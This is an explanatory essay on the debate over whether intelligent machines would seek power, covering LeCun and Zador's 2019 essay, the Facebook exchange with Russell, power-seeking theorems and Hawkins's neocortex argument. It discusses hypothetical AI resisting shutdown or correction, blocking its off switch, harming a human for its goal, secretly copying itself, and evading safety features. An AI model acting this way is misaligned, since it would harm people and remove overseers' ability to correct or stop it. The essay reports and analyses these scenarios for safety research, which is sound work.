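# LeCun, Zador and Hawkins: the argument that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate

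## The 2019 essay: intelligence is a means, and evolution supplied the drive

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have long disagreed about whether a machine far more intelligent than people would try to take control from them. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the engineer and brain theorist Jeff Hawkins have all defended versions of a well-known argument that it would not. Animals compete for food, mates and rank because natural selection favoured ancestors that did so. No computer has that history, so according to this argument even a very intelligent one should not want to rule anybody unless its makers gave it that desire. Critics, among them the computer scientist Stuart Russell, reply that a machine could have good reason to seek power without wanting it for its own sake.

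The best-known statement of the argument is LeCun and Zador's short opinion piece *Don't Fear the Terminator*, which Scientific American published on 26 September 2019. LeCun was then Facebook's chief AI scientist and a computer science professor at New York University, and Zador was a neuroscience professor at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory.

Much of the dispute depends on what kind of goal a machine has. Suppose a hungry man goes to a bakery by car. His hunger is a *drive*, a goal built into a creature or machine, which it pursues for its own sake. A *final goal* is anything an agent pursues for its own sake, whether built in, like the man's wish to eat, or acquired, like a love of chess. Filling the car with petrol is an *instrumental goal*, which he pursues only because it helps him get to the bread. His satnav has an *objective function*, the quantity that an AI system is built or trained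 to maximise or minimise, which here is minutes on the road.

LeCun and Zador do not number their steps, but the argument runs as follows.

1. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and to apply them in pursuit of a goal. It supplies the means and leaves the goal open.
2. In living things, natural selection supplied the goals of surviving and reproducing, as instincts deep in the nervous systems of even the simplest organisms. Intelligence spread because it served those goals.
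3. AI systems did not pass through natural selection, so they never needed a survival instinct.
4. In a machine, therefore, intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it, and people are unlikely to end up under its control by accident.

LeCun and Zador compare intelligence to horns, claws and the ability to fly. A stag with large horns can win fights, but the horns do not make it want to fight. They suggest that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the cleverer of our primate ancestors used their intelligence to climb the social ladder. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper on natural selection and advanced AI, points out that this kind of optimism oddly implies that humans might have reason to fear intelligent life that evolved in a distant galaxy, but not an intelligence they built themselves.

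LeCun and Zador still see dangers in AI. They expect that someone will almost certainly turn it into a weapon. They cite an estimate that 47 per cent of US jobs may disappear in the long run, and they worry about inequality and about failures in systems that lives depend on. They allow that armies of superintelligent robots might fight a third world war, but argue that the robots would be following human orders and that humans would be to blame.

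The psychologist Steven Pinker had already made nearly the same case in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015). He called goals "extraneous" to intelligence and traced despots and killers to "testosterone-sensitive circuits in a certain species of primate". He thought fears of a robot takeover project the psychology of an alpha male onto intelligence in general.

### Elephants, orangutans and other apes

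LeCun and Zador cite two intelligent animals as evidence. They write that female Asian elephants live in tightly cooperative groups without clear hierarchies or matriarchs, while the males fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Female orangutans do not seek dominance, and the males occasionally fight over them.

The claim about hierarchy among female Asian elephants is well supported. *Fission–fusion processes weaken dominance networks of female Asian elephants* (De Silva, Schmid and Wittemyer, 2016) draws on 805 days of fieldwork in Uda Walawe National Park in Sri Lanka. The researchers counted pushes, chases, trunks laid over another animal's back, and signs of submission such as backing away from a water source. They recorded 75 such interactions among 74 females in 1,923 hours of following individual animals, plus other observations made along the way. Comparable records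 of African savannah elephants in Kenya contained 264 interactions among 66 females in 1,161 hours, even though they counted only aggression.

De Silva and colleagues tested whether the wins and losses formed a ranking by looking at elephants in groups of three. If A beats B and B beats C, a ranking requires A to beat C as well; if C beats A, the three form a cycle. Most groups were incomplete because many pairs never clashed, so the test relies on partial patterns. The Sri Lankan results looked no different from chance, with a P value of 0.64. The Kenyan results showed real order, even after the researchers randomly reduced them to 75 interactions. Age still mattered somewhat in Sri Lanka, where older females won 56 per cent of encounters and younger ones won 19 per cent; the rest were between females of the same age class. In Kenya the younger animal won only 8 per cent of the time.

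Observers could miss signs of rank among elephants. Chelliah, an outside scientist, told Mongabay for *Asian elephant herds lack clear matriarchs, strict hierarchies* (2016) that elephants may settle their rank through scent, slight changes of posture or sounds too low for people to hear. De Silva and colleagues think a strong hidden hierarchy is unlikely because these females seldom meet.

The essay's phrase "tightly cooperative" also fits the Sri Lankan females poorly. Their companions scatter into small, constantly changing parties, adults often go about alone, and females from different social units mostly ignore or avoid each other. De Silva and colleagues explain the weak hierarchy by this looseness and by the habitat behind it, which let a female leave rather than accept a low rank. The Sri Lankan park gets about 1,510 millimetres of rain a year, compared with 350 at the Kenyan site,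 its seasons are more predictable, and no predator there seriously threatens an elephant.

African elephants depend more on one another. In *Dominance rank relationships among wild female African elephants, Loxodonta africana*, Archie, Morrison and colleagues (2006) reported that older, larger females consistently dominated smaller, younger ones in families in Amboseli, Kenya, and Tarangire, Tanzania. Standard theory had predicted no settled hierarchy among elephants because their food is abundant and widely spread.

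Of these two closely related and clever elephant species, only one has a clear pecking order among females. This helps LeCun and Zador, since it suggests that intelligence does not settle how much an animal dominates its companions. It gives less support to their account of what does. A difference between the sexes cannot explain a contrast between females, and the proposed explanation is that rank matters where animals can gain from it and cannot easily avoid competing. The elephants' behavior presumably reflects natural selection more than individual calculation, so it does not prove that a reasoning machine would respond the same way. But dominance that rises and falls with its benefits does not quite fit the idea of a blind instinct either.

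The essay's claim about male elephants is better supported. Males compete for receptive females, and a surge of androgens (hormones that include testosterone) triggers musth, the condition in which a male advertises that he is ready to breed, according to *Social Behavior and Group Formation in Male Asian Elephants (Elephas maximus)*. Ratings of semi-captive elephants also support the claim, judging by the title of *Males have more aggressive and less sociable personalities than females*.

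Orangutans fit too, except that females do seem to compete, mainly by keeping apart. *Female-Female Competition in Bornean Orangutans* (Knott, Beaudrot and colleagues, 2008) drew on more than 22,300 hours of observation over nine years in Gunung Palung National Park in Indonesia. Adult females actively avoided each other, and Orangutan Republik's *Relationships mating strategies* reports only 29 aggressive encounters in the whole study. But each female also had her own core area, and preliminary evidence suggested that females defend these areas. *Flanged males have higher reproductive success in a completely wild orangutan population* (2024) documents that large males with cheek pads father more young.

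LeCun and Zador conclude from these cases that dominance-seeking goes with testosterone more than with intelligence. They give no figures, and evidence from other apes makes the rule seem too simple. *Chimpanzee females queue but males compete for social status* reports the sex difference they would expect, in which males gain and lose rank by competing while females wait their turn. But the females still have stable ranks, as do female gorillas, according to *Female gorillas form highly stable dominance relationships* (2025). In the communities covered by *Drivers of female power in bonobos* (2025), the average wild female won 61 per cent of her conflicts with males and outranked about 70 per cent of the males, although a male held the top rank in each community for at least some years. *The evolution of male–female dominance relations in primate societies* (2025) gives substantial support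 for the view that, across primates, females are more likely to dominate males in species where females compete hard with one another, so competition again explains much of the pattern.

### People: wanting power and getting it

"Even among humans," LeCun and Zador write, "those who seek positions of power are rarely the smartest among us." The question of who wants power is easily confused with the question of who gets it, but each needs its own evidence.

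The largest body of data on whether intelligence goes with a desire to dominate comes from *Intelligence-Personality Relations* (Stanek and Ones, 2023), a meta-analysis that pools the results of many earlier studies. No personality test measures a wish to rule the world, but several measure related traits. The table gives the correlation of each trait with general mental ability, corrected for measurement error, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

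| Trait | Correlation with general mental ability | People |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | .11 | 418,630 |
| Ambition | .06 | 46,473 |
| Narcissism | .03 | 8,609 |
| Machiavellianism (readiness to manipulate others) | .01 | 3,247 |
| Assertiveness | −.03 | 2,061 |

These correlations are very small. A correlation of .11 means that differences in intelligence account for about 1 per cent of the differences in dominance. Some of the pooled estimates shrink further when Stanek and Ones leave out Project Talent, the largest study in their database. One exception is Machiavellianism, which has a correlation of .13 with inductive reasoning across about 72,000 people, though this is still small.

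The correlation of .11 is about as good as evidence from people gets that intelligence and the wish to dominate are different things. The remark about "the smartest" is less well supported. The correlation is positive, so people who want to dominate are, if anything, slightly more intelligent than average. Few of them are among the very smartest, but that would be true of almost any group, because the very smartest are few. If both traits follow a bell curve, this correlation implies that about 14 per cent of the most dominant tenth of people also belong to the most intelligent tenth, compared with 10 per cent if the traits were unrelated.

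The nearest evidence on whether intelligence helps people get power is about leadership. Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004) concluded in *Intelligence and leadership* that the relationship is "considerably lower than previously thought". Their corrected correlation between intelligence test scores and other people's ratings of leadership was .17, so intelligence helps a little. However, being a well-regarded manager is only a rough proxy for holding power, and people differ far less from one another in intelligence than the machines in these scenarios would differ from people. The weak correlation among people is therefore little evidence of what a much larger gap in ability would allow.

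The data on the desire to dominate have a similar limit, because everyone who took those tests already had the full set of evolved drives. The results suggest that extra intelligence does not strengthen the drive to dominate, but they cannot show how a highly intelligent agent without that drive would behave when given a job.

The evidence for the testosterone claim is weaker in people than in elephants. Geniole, Bird and colleagues (2020), in *Is testosterone linked to human aggression*, pooled studies of people's normal hormone levels, of changes in those levels, and of experiments that gave people testosterone. They found a weak positive link with aggression and no strong evidence that the hormone causes aggression. An earlier meta-analysis of 42 human studies had put the correlation at .08, which is no larger than the figure for intelligence and dominance. Aggression is not the same as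 seeking rank, and some researchers now think testosterone has more to do with winning and keeping status than with violence. The claim could therefore still be true, but these human data don't support "more correlated with testosterone than with intelligence".

### The missing premise

LeCun and Zador ask why a sentient AI would want to take over the world and answer flatly that it wouldn't. Even if the biology is good enough, and intelligence alone creates no drive to dominate, their conclusion doesn't follow from that alone. It also depends on the unstated premise that only a built-in drive could lead a machine to seek power.

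The comparison with horns leaves out an intelligent system's ability to work out which steps will help it reach a goal. LeCun and Zador's own definition of intelligence, applying knowledge and skill to reach a goal, includes this ability. The man on his way to the bakery has no drive for petrol, but he buys it to get there. If money, computers or control over people would help a machine with the task its owners gave it, it could pursue them through ordinary use of its intelligence, without a drive supplied by evolution. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made the point about survival in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026): a sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will see that it needs to survive. Russell pressed the same objection on LeCun in 2019.

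Pinker had recognized this difficulty in 2015. He considered an AI so good at one of its programmed goals, such as commandeering energy, that it overrides others, such as human safety. That AI would need no drive to dominate, and Pinker's answer did not concern drives either. He said that engineers would build in safeguards as a matter of common sense, and that progress was so slow that they would have plenty of time. His claim about slow progress has held up poorly. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), an extract from his book *Enlightenment Now*, he added that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to understand what people meant by their instructions. That may be true, but it conflicts with the use he makes of it, given his first argument that goals are extraneous to intelligence. If they are, a machine can understand what its owners meant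 without having the goal of doing it.

An article on the website Human Progress defends the missing premise directly. It argues that fears of self-preserving machines lean too heavily on the analogy with living things, because a properly designed AI has goals that are conditional and under outside control. That may be so, but this argument relies on proper design, whereas the original relied on the absence of natural selection. The same shift occurs in the 2019 essay. LeCun and Zador first say that intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it", and end by saying that the robots "will remain under our command". The absence of an evolved drive supports the first claim, but the second depends on whether people manage to set the right goals and on what a capable machine would do to reach them.

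## The 2019 Facebook exchange: does a coffee-fetching robot need a survival instinct?

LeCun posted the essay on Facebook when it came out, and several researchers argued with him and Zador in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the thread. One commenter, Elliot Olds, challenged the essay's unstated premise that only a built-in drive could lead a machine to seek power. Olds gave the example of an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market, and argued that it would resist shutdown and try to become more powerful because both would help it make more money.

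Olds was describing *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different final goals share instrumental goals, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney credits the idea mainly to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who wrote about it in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Omohundro called these goals "basic AI drives", a confusing name because nobody has to build them in.

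### The coffee robot

Russell made the same point by modeling a coffee-fetching robot as a *Markov decision process* (MDP), a mathematical model of step-by-step decisions. An MDP lists the possible states of the world, the actions available to the agent in each state, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and the reward for each state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that maximizes expected reward. In Russell's MDP, the only reward comes from fetching the coffee. A human might switch the robot off before it does so, but the robot has a button that switches off the human. The optimal policy is to press that button, however small the risk that the human will interfere.

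Russell gave no numbers, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and there is a 1 per cent chance that the human switches the robot off before it arrives. If the robot leaves the human alone, its expected value is 0.99. If it can disable the human without any time or effort, it gets 1. It could also block the switch without hurting anyone, which would take time and effort worth 0.001. The table shows what each action is worth as the designers add penalties of 10.

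| Action | No penalties | Penalty for harm | Penalties for harm and for blocking the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the human alone | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Disable the human | 1 | −9 | −9 |
| Block the switch | 0.999 | 0.999 | −9.001 |

With no penalties, the robot disables the human to gain a hundredth of a coffee. If the designers penalise only harm, it blocks the switch instead. It leaves the human alone only if they penalise both harming the human and blocking the switch.

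This is enough to refute the essay's unstated premise, but the example also supports LeCun, because the robot has so little to gain that a penalty of 0.02 would have stopped it, if the penalty covered every way of interfering with the switch. The gain grows, though, with the chance of being switched off. If the human is 90 per cent likely to switch the robot off, leaving the human alone is worth only 0.1, while disabling the human is still worth 1.

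### LeCun's replies

LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and stupid enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He gave five replies.

One of LeCun's replies was that the robot's interest in its own survival ends when it delivers the coffee, after which anyone can turn it off. That is true of a task with a clear end, but it doesn't protect someone standing between the robot and the kitchen before the coffee is delivered. It also doesn't apply to Olds's stock-market AI, whose task has no end.

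LeCun put more weight on *safeguard terms*, parts added to the objective function to penalise harmful behavior. He said that leaving them out would be like building a car without brakes. Richard Mallah, another participant, answered that there are too many caveats to write them all in, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before they have got it right. Russell wanted an example of intelligent people choosing a bad objective, and LeCun supplied one by mentioning that Facebook had stopped maximising clickthroughs several years earlier and had more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell replied that this supported his point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people.

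LeCun thought the Facebook story was unremarkable because side effects appear and people correct them. Another of his five replies was that designers would need a way to add new terms to the objective when a machine misbehaved. People have long corrected children through education and companies through law, and he expected machines to be easier to correct because engineers can modify their objectives directly. Russell's counterexample was the fossil-fuel industry. He described a corporation as a machine that maximises a fixed objective, profit, and said that oil companies had anticipated global warming five decades earlier and outmanoeuvred everyone who tried to stop them. The comparison is imperfect because people with ordinary human drives run oil companies, but it does show that correction can fail when its target is strong enough to resist. A robot whose objective is to fetch coffee could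 have a reason to resist being changed to fetch tea, because after the change it would no longer fetch coffee.

LeCun also argued that even a superintelligent machine would be physically vulnerable, as people are to viruses. Zador made the related point that people might retaliate. Suppose that attacking the human carries a 5 per cent chance that other people destroy the robot before it gets the coffee. Attacking is then worth 0.95, less than the 0.99 from leaving the human alone. This is a good reply as long as people can retaliate, but that is in doubt if the machine is far more capable than they are.

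LeCun's remaining reply was that a second machine, built only to neutralise the dangerous one, would win every time if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones. He offered no evidence that they always do. Russell called the proposal terrifying and said the NRA, the American gun lobby, would approve. Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning researcher who was trying to mediate, took Russell to mean that the defending machines would carry weapons and could have badly chosen objectives of their own. LeCun answered that the defenders would be more like police, with authority over AI systems only.

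He suggested that powerful AI could also help to set the objectives of other AI. He based this idea on the generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces output such as images and another judges whether it looks real. Bengio, who knew these systems well, was not reassured. He said that such judges tend to be biased, and that a network trained against a fixed judge ends up producing a single kind of output.

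Apart from these five replies, LeCun claimed that instrumental goals are "much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives", and cited the orangutan's lack of interest in domination. But the instrumental account also predicts that lack of interest, because a solitary ape has little to gain by ruling other apes. The strength of an instrumental motive depends on the circumstances. In the coffee example, it is weak when the human is unlikely to interfere and nearly as strong as the final goal when interference is almost certain.

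### Is killing ever the best plan?

Zador disputed the example's assumption that killing the human is the robot's optimal solution. He argued that killing people is risky for a robot that is not omnipotent, while an omnipotent one has endless other ways to survive, such as putting an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. He concluded that killing all humans would be optimal in almost no scenarios.

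Russell replied that it was optimal in the MDP as he had defined it, and compared Zador to someone who denies that 2+2=4 by saying that one of the 2s might have been a 3. Zador answered that if the problem is to find X and Y that add up to 4, then 642 and −638 is a correct solution but hardly a natural one. He said people think of killing first because it is a solution that humans default to.

He may well be right about killing. But the forcefield example undermines the argument, because a robot that nobody can switch off is already out of human control, even without a survival instinct. Russell made this point in the thread. In the table, the robot that has too much to lose by hurting anyone does much the same thing.

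### Where the two sides part

Russell wanted machines that are uncertain what people want and that leave alone the parts of the world whose value is unclear to them, rather than machines with a better list of penalties. The coffee robot shows how this might work. Suppose the robot believes that when a human reaches for the switch, it is usually because the robot is about to do something bad, such as scald a child, worth −5. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is still 0.99. If it blocks the switch, it gets the coffee in the 99 per cent of cases where nobody would have interfered and −5 in the rest, minus 0.001 for blocking, which comes to 0.939. The robot therefore has a reason to let people switch it off, as long as it thinks they know something it does not.

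Bengio said the disagreement was about *value alignment*, which means making a machine's goals match what people want from it. LeCun and Zador thought people could achieve this, while Russell thought there might always be a gap for a powerful machine to exploit. Bengio suggested that perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of success and Russell was not, given what the other 0.1 per cent might bring. The figure was his guess at their attitudes, not a calculated probability. He also worried that a greedy or careless person could release a dangerous AI whatever safeguards everyone else had adopted.

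LeCun accepted much of this. He thought he and Russell might agree that nobody can foresee all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so objectives must be open to change, and people must change them when bad effects appear. But he doubted that anyone would accidentally build a system with a bad objective that was both impossible to modify and powerful enough to threaten humanity. He also objected that essentially no AI system of the day was autonomous. That was fair in 2019, but by 2025 Tarsney was describing "language agents" that take an objective in ordinary words, make a plan and carry it out.

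By this point LeCun's argument depended less on evolution than on his prediction that engineers would choose adequate safeguards and correct their mistakes in time.

### Counting goals

Russell's robot shows that one goal in one situation can give a machine a reason to disable people, but not how common such goals are. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to find out in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They cited both the essay and the Facebook thread as examples of the view that such fears come from treating machines as human.

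The central idea is to count the goals that favour each option. Suppose shutdown leads to one outcome, and staying on leaves a choice of three others. The values 9, 5, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the 9 falls on an outcome that the agent can reach only by staying on. So if all 24 are equally likely, staying on is best in three cases out of four. In the general proof, any set of rewards that makes shutdown best can be turned into one that favours staying on by swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of the other outcomes. Goals that favour shutdown can therefore never be in the majority.

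Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by how well an agent can do on average across many possible reward functions. If each outcome's reward is drawn evenly between 0 and 1, an agent with only one possible outcome gets 1/2 on average, an agent that can choose between two gets 2/3, and an agent that can choose among three gets 3/4. The result about shutdown applies to agents that care about their average reward over the long run, while an agent that cared only about the next step might have no preference. In their example from the video game Pac-Man, a ghost kills the player if the player moves left, so most reward functions make it better to go another way, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real scoring.

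Few real systems follow optimal policies, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the result to a wide range of decision procedures, including any that depend only on the expected utility of outcomes.

### What the theorems leave out

The obvious objection is that designers do not choose an AI's goals at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards and that some reward functions are likelier than others. They also say that their results do not prove that superintelligent machines will seek power, and that they do not yet understand when power-seeking agents would disempower others. Nor is the option that gives more power always better. If one road keeps three destinations open and another goes more directly to two of them, the first gives a traveler more power but is the best choice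 only for someone going to the third destination.

Turner later reviewed the Facebook exchange and found it badly confused. He thought the participants should have discussed how likely it is that seeking power is optimal, given the machine's environment and their beliefs about its objective. He credited the essay with one good point, that people choose the objective, so it need not reward seeking power.

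Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes much the same point at length. He separates three claims: that power would be useful to many agents, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. These other values play the same role as LeCun's safeguard term. The argument works if the machine really has such values, but Thorstad's reasons for expecting that are weaker than his criticism of the theorems. He asked GPT-4o, a language model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused and gave sensible reasons. But, as with Pinker's clever machine, a model that understands an objection may still not act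 on it.

Thorstad's criticism of the counting is harder to answer. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and that it can never leave. If Dreamland has ten final outcomes and staying active has three, the same counting makes Dreamland best in ten cases out of thirteen. Any sensible agent would arguably see the ten kinds of sheep-counting as much the same thing, but then the number of outcomes was never a good guide to what an agent would choose, and the original result about shutdown also loses its force as a prediction. Thorstad also questions whether the swapped goals are relevant to any real agent. He values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those numbers reversed would rob her, but that doesn't make Thorstad's honesty a matter of luck.

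This weakens the inference from the coffee robot to machines in general, but not the argument about the robot itself, because the robot's goal is known from the start.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's goals are random, and finds that less follows from this than Bostrom thought. Such an agent is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, to keep its present desires and to keep more choices open. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival or gathering resources. A machine that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to stop and hoard resources on the way, though Russell's argument would apply again if a person with an off switch stood in its path. Keeping choices open can even conflict with staying alive. Suppose the agent can either take a safe option that ends the game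 or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. An agent with random desires will usually choose roulette, because more possible plans begin with that choice. Gallow concludes that instrumental convergence contains "grains of truth" but is "mostly false".

He considers the preservation of desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, and it is also the most relevant to LeCun's plan to correct objectives later. Southan, Ward and Semler dispute even this item in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

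Tarsney finds more support for the idea. He argues that an agent with random goals is more likely to choose one position over another if it offers every prospect the other does and some more. Survival usually meets this condition, because an agent that survives can do nothing and get roughly the same result as if it had been destroyed. Gallow reaches a different conclusion about survival partly because he lets the agent care about any difference between two futures, including how each came about.

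Tarsney himself cautions that it is often impossible to say which of two positions is more powerful. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome does better in the first position, where it can be sure of avoiding that outcome. An agent that likes only one outcome does better in the second, where its chance of getting it is 1/2 instead of 1/3. Nobody can predict which position an agent will choose without knowing its goal.

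This problem fades as an agent approaches absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost anything is useful for almost any goal. So we can infer little from instrumental convergence about a machine with many rivals of similar strength, and more about one that could plausibly overpower everyone. LeCun's reply that machines are vulnerable is therefore strongest in the least dangerous cases.

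### Zador on balancing goals

By 2024 Zador had come to doubt the kind of safeguard LeCun had relied on. He told Middlebrooks, in *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI* (2024), that when engineers want a system to pursue several objectives, they usually give each one a weight and add them up. He called this approach "very impoverished" and said it was brittle and had not been effective.

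If the coffee robot's penalty for harm is 10, it will accept up to a one-in-a-thousand chance of hurting someone to remove a 1 per cent risk to the coffee. If the penalty is a million, a one-in-a-million chance of scalding somebody makes fetching coffee worth less than standing still. No single penalty is obviously right, and one that works in a kitchen may not work in a hospital. This difficulty is hard to reconcile with LeCun's assurance in 2019 that "simple terms in the objective" would easily prevent the behavior Russell feared.

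Zador said animals do better. A hungry animal stops looking for food when a predator appears, and evolution has added new objectives that work properly with the old ones. He did not think anyone knew how biology does this or how to do it in a machine. He wanted a robot that would wash his dishes, not step on him, and do something appropriate if the house caught fire. Like an individual ant, it need not value its own life as people do, but it must be able to weigh its objectives against one another.

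Zador also contributed to a roadmap for using neuroscience to make AI safer, released in late 2024 and revised in 2025, which treats humans as an attractive model for safe AI. In their essay, he and LeCun had argued that machines were safe because they had not gone through the evolution that gave animals their drives. He later took the view that machines had also missed whatever evolution did to keep those drives in balance.

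## Hawkins: a machine modelled on the neocortex would have no goals of its own

LeCun and Zador argued that machines lack drives because they did not evolve. Hawkins, who co-founded the handheld-computer company Palm before turning to brain research, reaches a similar conclusion from anatomy. He holds that intelligence and drives come from different parts of the brain, so engineers can copy intelligence without copying the drives. His book *A Thousand Brains* (2021) has one chapter on the existential risks of machine intelligence and another on those of human intelligence, and he finds much less to fear in the machines.

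Hawkins wants to copy the *neocortex*, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain. In people it is about 2.5 millimetres thick and, spread flat, about the size of a large dinner napkin. He calls it the organ of intelligence and credits it with nearly everything we mean by that word, from vision to mathematics. He calls the rest of the brain the *old brain* and believes it is the source of drives and emotions. He says a crocodile has roughly our brain without a proper neocortex, and it still finds its way around and cares for its young.

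Hawkins defines intelligence as the ability to learn a model of the world, and he compares the model to a map. A map can show the way to a town, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to go there. An aggressive person and a kind one can use equally good maps for opposite purposes, because the purposes come from the old brain. A machine with only an artificial neocortex would have a model of the world but no goals of its own.

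Hawkins explains how the two parts work together through an imaginary conversation. The old brain is hungry and wants food. The neocortex answers that two nearby places have had food before. One route follows a river, and the other crosses an open field where tigers live. The neocortex reports this calmly, without preferring either route. The old brain associates tigers with danger, so at the word "tiger" it releases chemicals that in effect order the neocortex to drop that plan.

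In a 2021 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hawkins said it was certainly possible to build a machine that models the world deeply and does not care whether it lives or dies. When Fridman said this was not completely obvious to him, Hawkins replied, "It's obvious to me." Like LeCun and Zador, he traced the desire to live to evolution, and he pointed out that the hummingbird in his garden cares about its offspring without being clever. He said a very smart car would learn its owner's habits but would not one day get tired of driving.

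### Is there a reptile under the neocortex?

Hawkins's account of the brain's anatomy is open to objection. Reptiles and birds have a structure called the pallium that is closely related to the neocortex, so mammals did not simply add a new layer to a crocodile's brain. One comparison found no obvious difference in intelligence between a bird pallium and a primate neocortex with the same number of neurons. The thalamus, hippocampus and cerebellum, all of which Hawkins assigns to the old brain, also contribute to thinking, and the human thalamus and cerebellum grew along with the neocortex.

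Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI and credits Hawkins with getting him interested in the subject, accepts these objections but thinks Hawkins is right in spirit. He divides the brain by function instead of age. A learning part starts with no useful knowledge and improves with experience. It includes the neocortex, hippocampus, amygdala, and parts of the basal ganglia, thalamus and cerebellum. A steering part, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, pushes the learning part towards plans that help the animal survive and reproduce.

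This preserves most of the argument, since what matters for AI is whether engineers can separate learning from motivation, not which evolved first. But it changes where the division between them falls. Byrnes thinks the basal ganglia help store what the brain has learned about which plans are worth pursuing. If he is right, an engineer who copied the whole learning part would also copy some of the machinery for wanting things, though not the signals that train it.

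### Can a neocortex form goals by itself?

Hawkins asserts that an isolated neocortex would create no goals, but he does not fully argue for this claim. A 2023 philosophical defence offers two premises to support it: emotions originate outside the neocortex, and the neocortex needs emotions to form goals.

The first premise draws on the work of the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp. Experiments that stimulated areas deep in the brain produced seven basic emotions, including fear, rage and care. All mammals seem to share these emotions, although their neocortices differ greatly. This suggests that the emotions evolved before the neocortex and arise in deeper parts of the brain.

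The second premise has weaker support, by the defence's own account. Part of that support comes from the neurologist Antonio Damasio's patients, who had lost much of their emotion through brain damage. They could still reason well, but they made disastrous life decisions and often could not decide at all. The defence also includes a thought experiment in which a virtual roller coaster makes the rider feel sick. The nausea replaces the goal of finishing the ride with the goal of taking off the headset.

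Nausea can create a goal, but this doesn't show that every goal needs an emotion. A chess program has no feelings, but it has a goal because a programmer gave it a way to score positions. Evidence from Damasio's patients suggests that reasoning needs something to rank the options. In a machine, the ranking could come from any number that the system is designed to increase.

The machine that the defence proposes does have goals. Its permanent goals would be to learn about the world and to answer questions, and its designers would place both outside the artificial neocortex. It would ask people about their preferences when unsure, and give up on a question after a set time. People would check its answers and supervise anything that resulted from them, so it would not need to control factories or transport. These restrictions are sensible, but they don't follow from the nature of the neocortex,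 so designers would have to choose and keep them.

Another part of the defence is that the steps towards an answer are only intermediate results, not subgoals. This distinction doesn't seem to help, because if switching off the timer were a useful step towards an answer, the danger would be the same whatever the step was called.

### An order to stop

Hawkins acknowledges the worry that a machine might pursue a harmful goal and refuse to stop, but he thinks this would require two improbable things. The machine would have to accept its first request but ignore later ones, and it would have to have enough resources to defeat every human effort to stop it.

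On the first, he asks why anyone would design such a machine. He had made the same point in 2020, in spoken comments on Russell's book *Human Compatible* that members then discussed on the forum of Numenta, the company he co-founded. He could not see why a machine would keep pursuing an objective he had given it after he said "stop that please". He said that he might pursue something aggressively himself, but would say OK if someone asked him not to.

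Steve, a forum member, replied that the trouble would come earlier, while the robot still had its old objective. He compared the robot to a novelist halfway through a masterpiece, who would not want to die before finishing it and would be just as unwilling to have brain surgery that removed the desire to write.

Steve also thought Hawkins overstated Russell's claim by saying that a machine would *always* find a way to prevent people from stopping it. To do that, a machine needs long-term planning, some awareness of itself and its surroundings, and the ability to reason across different subjects. A machine might also let people switch it off if it had an objective such as doing whatever its overseer wants. Researchers are working on ways to avoid the problem by withholding any one of these abilities or by giving the machine such an objective, though Steve did not think anyone had yet shown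 how to build a machine that reliably has the right properties.

Hawkins's second improbability is more persuasive. He says that to prevent people from stopping it, a machine would need control of most of the world's communications, production and transportation, or some means of blackmail such as nuclear weapons. People already guard against other people gaining such power, by not letting anyone control the whole internet and by requiring several people to launch a missile. These precautions would make a takeover much harder. But a machine need not start with that much control. Byrnes imagines one that runs a company with the sole goal of raising its share price. It does well for a year or two while secretly copying itself across the internet, earning money and hiring freelancers for odd jobs whose purpose they do not know.

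Hawkins also expects engineers to build in safety features, like the system that makes his car brake before a collision even if his foot is on the accelerator. Byrnes favours such features, especially while a machine is still learning. But unlike a car, an intelligent robot may look for ways around its safety features. If engineers add a simple program that blocks the robot from copying its own code, and the robot has a reason to copy itself, the program is an obstacle to get past, and the robot is much more intelligent than the program.

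### The judge of plans

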